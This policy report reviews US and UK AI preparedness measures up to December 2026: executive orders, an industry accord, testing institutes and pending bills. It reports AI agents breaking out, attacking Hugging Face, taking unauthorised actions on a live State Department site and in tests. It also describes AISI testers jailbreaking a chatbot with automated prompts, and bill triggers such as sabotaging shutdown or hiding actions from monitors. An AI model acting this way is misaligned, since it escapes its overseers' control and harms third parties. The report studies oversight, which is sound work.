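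CNAS was right about authority, because the October practices are voluntary and no later order has let an agency require what the plan only encourages. The administration has also spread the leading roles across government, although CNAS wanted CAISI to lead on AI risks. In June 2026 Trump told the NSA to decide which models need special attention and the Treasury to form a centre for software vulnerabilities. In October the Pentagon's technology chief took charge of incident reporting. There may be good reasons for each choice (the NSA, for example, has classified expertise that a standards agency lacks), but an employee with an urgent warning would still have some trouble knowing whom to call.

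### The June 2026 order on early access to models

By spring 2026, frontier models had become good enough at finding software vulnerabilities to alarm officials. In April, Anthropic announced that it would give its Mythos model to selected partners first so that they could strengthen their defences. The White House prepared an order on government access to such models. It invited leading AI executives to the signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it (Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

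Trump said he disliked parts of the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*. The May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

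Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gives agencies 60 days to design a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies have the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model qualifies, give officials access to it, and work with them to choose which outside partners get access next.

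A separate instruction gives the Treasury, working with the NSA and CISA, 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. Companies and infrastructure operators would use it, again voluntarily, to find software vulnerabilities, confirm them, and coordinate repairs. The clearinghouse resembles the information-sharing centre in the Action Plan but has a different lead department and a narrower purpose.

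The June order has less in common with Biden's order than some press accounts suggested when they treated it as a return to his policy. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, for example, said the new order's structure closely matched the requirement that Trump had revoked.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those above a computing threshold | Those that choose to take part |
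| Trigger | A published number of operations | A classified cyber test, with the NSA's director deciding |
| What government receives | Training plans, security measures and test results | Access to the model itself |
| When | Continuously, starting with plans to train | For up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Legal duty on companies | Yes, under the Defense Production Act | None |

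Trump's order goes further than Biden's in one respect, because officials with access to a model can run tests that its developer has not thought of or would prefer not to run. But developers can decline to give access, and the order ties access to a planned release and selects models only by their cyber capabilities. Under the June framework, officials could easily miss a model kept for internal research, as in Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario. Under Biden's reporting duty, they would probably have known that the training run was coming.

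Under another clause of the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Harris and colleagues had made licensing central to the Gladstone plan. The clause limits how agencies may read that section and could not stop Congress from passing a licensing law, but it shows the administration's position clearly enough to score federal licensing as refused by the executive.

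### The accord of 29 September

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all artificial intelligence, and an order he signed the same day requires federal agencies to use it.) The companies committed to internal controls over their frontier models, an external auditor, and review by a board committee.

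This design only partly resembles the way listed companies control their finances, because financial auditors work to established standards and executives can face prosecution for certifying false accounts. Trump has called the accord "morally binding" (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026), but a company that ignored it would break no law.

Voluntary commitments can still acquire some legal weight. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that they can over time shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them. A court hearing a negligence claim might then ask why a developer had no external auditor. That would help only after someone had suffered harm and sued.

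The accord had no public timetable for two months. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials and the six companies agreed on one on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for checking that models do not enter digital systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim", but do not promise, to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

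None of these deadlines had arrived by 4 December. As with OpenAI's outside assessors, the score should depend on the terms the auditors work under in practice. Under the accord, the companies also hire their own auditors. Wasil and colleagues wanted government inspectors, whose employer would not depend on the company for its next contract.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.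 Clayton, a Wall Street lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, has no background in technology.

The task force's charter directs it to review the risks of AI and the existing channels for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. It must then recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal. The restriction to existing authorities directs the task force towards better use of powers the government already has and away from a new power to halt a system.

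The task force responded to an incident before its first formal meeting. Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website, and it reported the matter to the government itself. The task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Its leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate delay or inadequate repairs. They cited no statute or penalty, so on its own the demand is roughly equivalent to a strongly worded request, though the leaders have influence over federal contracts and investigations.

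The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, as Gold (2026) first reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, this started a 120-day period for settling how government should handle the technology. Counted from the meeting, that period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". It put Michael in charge of a system through which AI companies would warn government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar events. Clayton and the national cyber director took on a working group for the accord. According to a White House account, nobody discussed new laws or rules.

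Four weeks later, on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Task force members also discussed how to let infrastructure operators report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the task force has urged agencies to limit the liability of AI companies that report critical incidents. Emergent is a software vendor, so an agency must confirm its claim before it can count towards a score.

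This kind of protection could make companies more willing to report, particularly those that fear their reports will become evidence against them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already shields businesses that share information about cyber threats from some claims under wiretapping and surveillance law, but as of November it was due to expire in December 2026. A task force cannot extend a statute, so Congress would have to renew it.

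The Justice Department has set up its own body to work with Clayton's. A memorandum of 13 October, which the department announced on 5 November, created a task force to organise its criminal and civil cases involving AI and act as the main point of contact. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists its other duties, including advising on legislation that promotes AI "without burdensome regulation". The task force should help prosecutors avoid working against each other, but its listed duties do not include deciding who leads when an AI system is causing damage.

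Clayton's task force does some of the work that CNAS had wanted a White House working group to do, but it has different leaders, so it is listed separately. Its reported tasks include neither regular drills nor contingency plans for specific scenarios, which CNAS and Wasil et al. had both requested.

### A channel to Beijing

The United States also announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Wasil and colleagues and CNAS had both asked for something similar, and CNAS had specifically said that Washington should discuss real-time incident response with other countries, including adversaries. If an agent trained in one country attacked hospitals in the other, a quick message might keep the victim from mistaking an accident for an act of war.

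On 29 September, Trump said that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews. This is compatible with the announcement, since governments can warn each other without agreeing on rules. The announcement shows that officials wanted a channel, but a working one also needs named contacts on both sides, agreement about which incidents to report, and some practice.

### The case against binding rules

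The administration's main argument, as Trump puts it, is that Chinese companies may overtake American developers if the Americans slow down to satisfy regulators. Clayton has presented this partly as a safety argument. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, and he argued that the leading country is better able to deal with the dangers, particularly those from its adversaries. On this view, a rule that causes the United States to lose its lead could make Americans less safe even if it works as intended.

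Officials also object to federal review of models in principle. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* quotes a White House statement that it was not overseeing AI models because "that level of government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. Trump says federal law enforcement can already deal with people who misuse AI, and his June order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses it to break into computers.

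The voluntary approach has some advantage in speed. Commerce took more than ten months after Biden's order to propose a reporting rule, which was not yet final when Trump took office. In October 2026 the agencies published their incident practices within days of the task force's demand for disclosure, although the NIST workshop had done some of the preparation in May. Companies may also speak more freely to officials who cannot punish them. A duty that applied only to American developers would not address a dangerous model trained elsewhere.

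The argument from law enforcement is weaker because it assumes there is a criminal. The hacking statute generally requires intent to gain access without permission. In a control incident, as the government's own agencies define it, nobody told the agent to do what it did, so a prosecutor might find negligence at the company but no person who meant to break in. Prosecution also comes after the damage that preparedness is meant to limit.

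Events in 2026 also count against relying on disclosure alone. CNA reported that companies often took weeks or months to reveal that their agents had broken out, and in some cases did so only after independent researchers had found out. Anthropic reported to the State Department without a legal duty to do so, but a less willing company might not, and any company might report too late for officials to help. The China argument is stronger against licensing, which could delay a release by months, than against a duty to notify an agency within a day, since a developer can keep working after sending a notice.

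### Scores on 4 December 2026

The Action Plan's items are recommendations to agencies, so each starts as "formally proposed" and moves to a higher status only when an agency acts. Published guidance counts as an executive act even though companies may ignore it. "Unconfirmed" means that public evidence is not enough to tell whether a measure is operating. Halting authority has no entry because no president in this period created a new power to halt an AI system.

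| Measure | Function | Highest point reached | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports under Executive Order 14110 | Monitoring | Ordered by the executive | Revoked |
| Commerce's quarterly reporting rule | Monitoring | Formally proposed | Lapsed |
| Coordination group in the 2024 memorandum | Coordination | Ordered by the executive | Unconfirmed |
| Classified testing in the 2024 memorandum | Monitoring | Ordered by the executive | Unconfirmed; a 2026 order gives the NSA a similar task |
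| Action Plan: AI in incident response standards | Coordination | Ordered by the executive | In force, as voluntary guidance |
| Action Plan: revised CISA playbooks | Coordination | Formally proposed | Unconfirmed |
| Action Plan: information-sharing centre | Early warning | Formally proposed | Unconfirmed |
| Early access to models under Executive Order 14409 | Monitoring | Ordered by the executive | Order in force, voluntary for companies; operation unconfirmed |
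| Cybersecurity clearinghouse under the same order | Early warning | Ordered by the executive | Order in force; operation unconfirmed |
| Federal licensing of frontier models | Monitoring | Refused | None |
| White House accord: auditors and internal controls | Monitoring | Agreed voluntarily | Not yet in force; first deadline 31 December 2026 |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordination | Ordered by the executive | In force; 120-day period under way |
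| Federal system for companies' incident reports | Incident reporting | Ordered by the executive | Not yet in force |
| Justice Department task force | Coordination | Ordered by the executive | In force |
| US-China incident channel | Coordination | Agreed voluntarily | Unconfirmed |

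## The British and American AI testing institutes

Britain and the United States each set up a public institute in 2023 to test frontier AI models, and both were still operating on 4 December 2026. They carry out two of the five functions, monitoring and early warning. Neither has ever had a legal right to access models, so both rely on agreements with companies. In September 2026 the British institute did not have early access to at least one important American model, and the government announced in October that access had been restored.

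### Two foundings and three new names

Rishi Sunak's government created the UK AI Safety Institute shortly before hosting the summit in November 2023. The US AI Safety Institute opened that month inside NIST, under Biden's executive order on AI. The US institute kept working after Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Peter Kyle, then Britain's science secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that Britain's institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). He wrote to the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle 2025, *Letter AI Security Institute*). He also told MPs that the work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), which republishes parliamentary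 proceedings.

Kyle said these had always been the team's priorities, and its early work largely supports his claim. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that the first results the team published, in May 2024, covered cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomy, and the strength of developers' safeguards. A speaker in a January 2026 debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), called the change inexplicable and said it confused safety with security.

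The renaming of the American institute as CAISI, on 3 June 2025, was more openly political. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said censorship and regulation had been "used under the guise of national security". Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists its new tasks, which included making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified tests for national security risks, and checking foreign systems for backdoors. The testing changed little, since CAISI still examined cyber, biological and chemical dangers. By November 2026 the administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

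### Money and staff

AISI had just over 30 staff in London in May 2024. Two years later it had roughly 100 staff, from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million of government backing, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express.

CAISI is much smaller than AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, made up of a $10 million appropriation from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. It put AISI's funding at almost six times as much and its staff at more than three times as many. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) counted $10 million for CAISI and called it about an eighth of the British budget. Both comparisons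 imply that AISI gets roughly $80 million to $90 million a year, so the £360 million must cover several years.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in 2026 | About 100 | About 30 at most, from Transformer's comparison |
| Money in 2026 | About $80–90 million, from the two comparisons | $10 million, plus about $5 million of a loan |
| Testing to date | More than 30 frontier models by November 2025 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
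| Director in November 2026 | Henry de Zoete | None permanent; the head of NIST is acting director |

The testing figures are not directly comparable, because an institute can evaluate the same model several times. Pay also affects recruitment. Haven (2024) noted in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* that leading AI researchers in private companies could earn nearly $1 million a year, far more than a government agency typically offers.

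### What companies agree to

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024, giving the institute access to new models before and after public release, as SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute* reported. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their terms to fit Trump's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described these five companies as all the major American frontier labs, although Meta was not among them.

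Developers also supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Testers can use these versions to measure what a model could do for someone who had got past its protections. The newer agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use information they could not share with a company's ordinary staff.

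In other tests, AISI's testers try to get past a model's safeguards. In one session that the New York Times watched, four AISI specialists asked a chatbot for help in making anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. AISI's testers needed about six hours to get hacking advice from a new OpenAI model. AISI passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

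Companies can refuse testing without legal consequence, and those that take part decide whether to act on what the testers find. At the 2023 summit, leading companies agreed to early testing, but by May 2024 the new institute had been unable to get some developers' models. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that MPs on the science committee asked the next government to name any company that had refused. Haven found that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had given access by June 2024, but it was uncertain whether OpenAI had shared anything before launch.

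Ministers have been reluctant even to use publicity to press companies to cooperate. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had each provided their latest models before release. AI minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Naming a company might make it less willing to cooperate next time, but without names outsiders cannot tell how well the voluntary system works.

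By spring 2026 AISI appeared to have good access to AI models. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister told the Lords that AISI later tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

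### How early access lapsed and returned

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI. This was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. De Zoete told a Commons committee that no organisation outside the United States had access. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, reportedly also without British testing.

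Politico reported that the White House made the request to keep these models back. The Office of the National Cyber Director wanted American agencies to test them, and to secure American systems, before the companies shared them with allies. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior official who said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI receiving Mythos in April and testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested, or American reviewers had previously finished before the British began testing.

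It is also unclear whether the request explains Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1. Mint understood Anthropic to be following the request, but British officials had earlier told the Financial Times that the decision pointed to a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. According to Bloomberg, Anthropic gave AISI no explanation.

Narayan announced on 12 October that Britain had kept its pre-release access to the most powerful models. Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV Profit as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, describes this as the reversal of an American policy that required White House approval first. Narayan had reportedly lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

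He said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list the others, so it is unconfirmed whether AISI ever received the ones it had missed. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The Commons science committee had warned in July, before the lapse, that Britain might not be able to rely even on its allies for access to technology, according to the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*.

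### AISI's warnings

AISI has reported a rapid change in what models can do. In May 2024, its tests found that five public models could solve basic and intermediate cyber challenges but could not finish long tasks without human help. The models made sensible plans, but then failed to correct early mistakes or reported steps as complete when they were not.

AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, found that models succeeded at apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from under 10 per cent two years earlier. One model had completed a task that would require a human expert with up to ten years of experience. The length of the cyber tasks that models could do unaided was doubling every eight months. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that AISI broke through the safeguards of every system it tested, but that finding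 a method that worked across a model's safety rules now took several hours, compared with minutes for earlier generations.

AISI took care not to present that report as policy advice. A year later it gave a blunter warning in a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, which he asked it to publish after he appeared before the Liaison Committee of senior MPs on 30 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that AISI was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warned that, on the current course, AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* adds that AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion.

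This meets part of what think tanks had asked for. Harris and colleagues, and later Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, wanted officials to agree in advance on signs of danger. Britain has people watching for such signs and a route to the prime minister, but no threshold that obliges anyone to act. Burnham chose how to respond to the letter, and a less interested prime minister could have ignored it.

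In June 2026, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing model assessments, so the public no longer receives its warnings, though American officials may still receive them privately. In August, members of Congress began asking why the administration had stopped publication.

### What became of CNAS's requests

In November 2025 CNAS asked the government to make CAISI its centre of technical expertise on AI, name it the lead agency for AI risks, and fund it sufficiently. CAISI has the expertise but has had much less success in getting authority and funding. Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

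In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Burns had given up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country to take the post, but officials were reportedly worried about his ties to the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months.

CAISI's limited authority was clearest when the administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI appears to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. But according to Transformer, the outcome depended mainly on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI also played a minor role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

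OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. This difference fits with the gap in staff and money between the two institutes, but the evidence is imperfect because CAISI may have reported findings privately or in classified form.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress CAISI's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money, which could happen even if the critics are right.

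Congress would have to approve any increase in CAISI's funding. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June 2026, would write CAISI into law and raise its funding to $20 million, about a quarter of AISI's. A separate draft proposed $100 million, but a House rule stopped members from exceeding the ceiling set by the appropriations committee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million CAISI could do roughly what it does now, "a little bit better".

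### A British power to demand access

Parliament has never given AISI statutory powers. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether ministers planned to do so, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records. The government's position had softened by August 2026, after AI agents took unauthorised actions during AISI's own tests. Narayan defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

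The fullest official criticism of the voluntary system is the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The committee calls AISI's work invaluable but stresses that AISI "is not a regulator". It finds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release or learn about incidents, or that anyone will act if AISI thinks a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees. The committee lists the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of ten gaps in British safeguards.

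The House of Commons select committee proposed leaving AISI as it is and creating a separate regulator with its own powers. AISI would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and the regulator would enforce those decisions, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, had also called in July for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models.

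Keeping the two bodies apart is sensible, because developers may show their weaknesses more readily to people who cannot punish them. But in September 2026, a British power to demand access would have affected some models more than others. Regulators could have made testing a condition of selling Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol in Britain, and the companies would have had to weigh British law against a request from the White House. Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organisations, so there were no British sales to block. The committee notes that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction.

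AISI's accountability to Parliament has also been informal. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair complained that its request to meet AISI had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, 2026). AISI did give evidence in October, alongside four AI companies.

### Scores on 4 December 2026

The committee's recommendation counts as a formal proposal because it comes from an official body of the House of Commons, to which ministers are expected to reply. The entry for CAISI as lead agency is blank because no official answer to CNAS's request is on record. The administration has given CAISI a leading role in some model tests, but that is a narrower job than lead agency.

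| Measure | Highest point reached | Present status |
|---|---|---|
| Founding of AISI | Ordered by the executive | In force |
| Founding of CAISI | Ordered by the executive | In force |
| AISI's early access to models | Agreed voluntarily | In force, after a lapse in September 2026 |
| CAISI's early access to models | Agreed voluntarily | In force |
| AISI's funding | Ordered by the executive | In force |
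| Increase in CAISI's funding to $20 million | Formally proposed | Pending |
| AISI's public reports and warnings | Ordered by the executive | In force |
| CAISI's public model assessments | Ordered by the executive | Lapsed |
| CAISI as lead agency for AI risks | | |
| Statutory basis for CAISI | Formally proposed | Pending |
| British statutory power to require access to models | Formally proposed | Pending |

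### Why the institutes survived

The institutes are arguably the clearest success in AI preparedness, because both survived a change of government. AISI began under Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, and tripled in size, with most of the growth under Labour. CAISI kept testing models under President Trump, who had promised to undo President Biden's AI policy.

A less flattering explanation is that the institutes survived because they cannot compel companies to do anything. Biden's 2023 order led to both the American institute and the reporting duty on developers. Trump's revocation of the order ended the duty, but the institute, which worked by agreement, continued. Its testers cost little and could not delay a product, so the companies had no strong reason to oppose it. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

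CAISI lost a director, its publications and much of its influence even though it had no powers. A lack of powers also does not explain why British ministers kept funding AISI, the larger institute. Bloomberg's explanation is that AISI gives Britain a foothold in AI and a different role from the EU, which regulates the industry more aggressively. AISI has also been useful to the companies, which fix the weaknesses it finds.

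The favourable reading is therefore convincing for AISI's expertise and much less so for CAISI, which exists but has weakened. The sceptical reading is stronger on what happens after a test. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight. He undervalues the repairs companies make voluntarily, but he is right about the case that matters most in an emergency, because neither institute could stop a developer from releasing a model after testers found a serious danger in it.

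## Bills in the US Congress

Neither testing institute has the power to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model, but Congress could give that power to a federal agency. Members have introduced several bills since 2024 that would do this in some form, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. The preparedness measures that Congress passed were short sections of the annual defence authorisation act, and they bind officials, not AI companies.

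A bill normally goes first to a committee, which may hold a markup, a session in which members amend the bill and vote on it. Most bills never get a markup. Pending bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### Testing before release

In April 2024 four senators, led by the Republican Mitt Romney and the Democrat Jack Reed, published a framework for overseeing the most powerful models. The framework covered only extreme biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers. In December they introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review such models. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later, and Romney retired.

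Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025 (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill would have the Energy Department set up a testing programme within 90 days for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data and weights, and details of how they built it. A developer that refused could not release the model and would owe at least $1 million per day of violation.

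The bill sets no minimum standard for models. A developer that supplied everything required could release a model that performed badly, even after receiving a government report on its risks. This makes the bill narrower than a licensing law, although the requirement to hand over model weights is a heavy burden because each extra copy could be stolen.

The definitions are much looser: "loss of control" includes any behaviour contrary to a developer's instructions, which could include an ordinary software fault. Such a broad definition does little harm when it only guides testing, but it would be a poor trigger for an emergency order. The programme would also recommend containment protocols and contingency plans, and draft options for managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization".

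By June 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee had taken no action on the bill since receiving it, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025). A later draft from the Office of Sen. Blackburn has a title on AI risk with almost the same section headings as the bill, including the obligation to take part.

### Whistleblowers and voluntary reports

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, is a cosponsor. The bill would meet a request that CNAS made later that year. It would forbid companies to retaliate against employees who report AI dangers or security weaknesses, and would let those who lose their jobs seek reinstatement and back pay. It would not require a new agency or give officials control over models.

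The bill went to the Education and Workforce Committee and had not had a markup eighteen months later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The American Leadership in AI Act, which Lieu and Obernolte introduced in April 2026, packages more than 20 earlier proposals and includes support for whistleblowers. It has not had a markup either.

The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9333) is an even lighter measure. According to a summary from House Science Committee Republicans, it would have NIST run a voluntary programme, with a national database, for reports of AI vulnerabilities and failures. It is unconfirmed how far the bill has moved.

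### The Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face. The bill covers systems that would cost more than $100 million to train at cloud prices and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Operators would have to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. They would also have to keep the ability to block users, reduce a system's computing power, disable individual capabilities or shut the system down.

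The homeland security secretary could order any of these steps after consulting other officials and finding that a covered incident had occurred. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists several triggers, including a system that sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides its actions from monitors or pursues a goal its developer did not intend. Unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage also counts. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger, and the company would carry it out. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

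The bill therefore covers a narrow group but gives officials fairly broad power to issue orders. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that it would work. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he calls it "very unlikely" that government could use the power immediately against a cyber intrusion, and warns that companies might do only the required minimum. His concern about speed is reasonable, since 15 days is a long time during an intrusion. But a working shutdown mechanism would be useful to the company even if officials never issued an order.

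The bill's narrow scope is a more serious problem. It might not have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, because it applies to systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing, and the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model. Read literally, the revenue test could also exempt a new model in its first months, when people know least about how it behaves.

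Lieu told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass the bill before the session ends. The bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu has since won the fourth-ranking post among House Democrats and takes it up in January.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, on the same day as Lieu's. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and no action since the bill went to two committees.

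The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly independent audit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also face assessments by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses. The bill's definition of a "critical safety incident" covers stolen model weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to escape monitoring.

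Developers must describe in their frameworks how they decide whether to use a model internally, so the bill covers activity inside the company, where Wasil and colleagues set their loss-of-control scenario. The bill could become weaker over time because officials may raise the computing threshold but have no stated power to lower it as training methods improve.

According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill would also let the commerce secretary order a company to suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Commerce could therefore act before any harm occurred, including against a model still in development, whereas Lieu's bill applies only after an incident in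 a commercial product.

Trahan is rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

### The Sanders-Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the broadest of these bills, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 and 24 September 2026. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), the bill would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A new cabinet department would monitor frontier models and supervise the destruction of any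 superintelligence.

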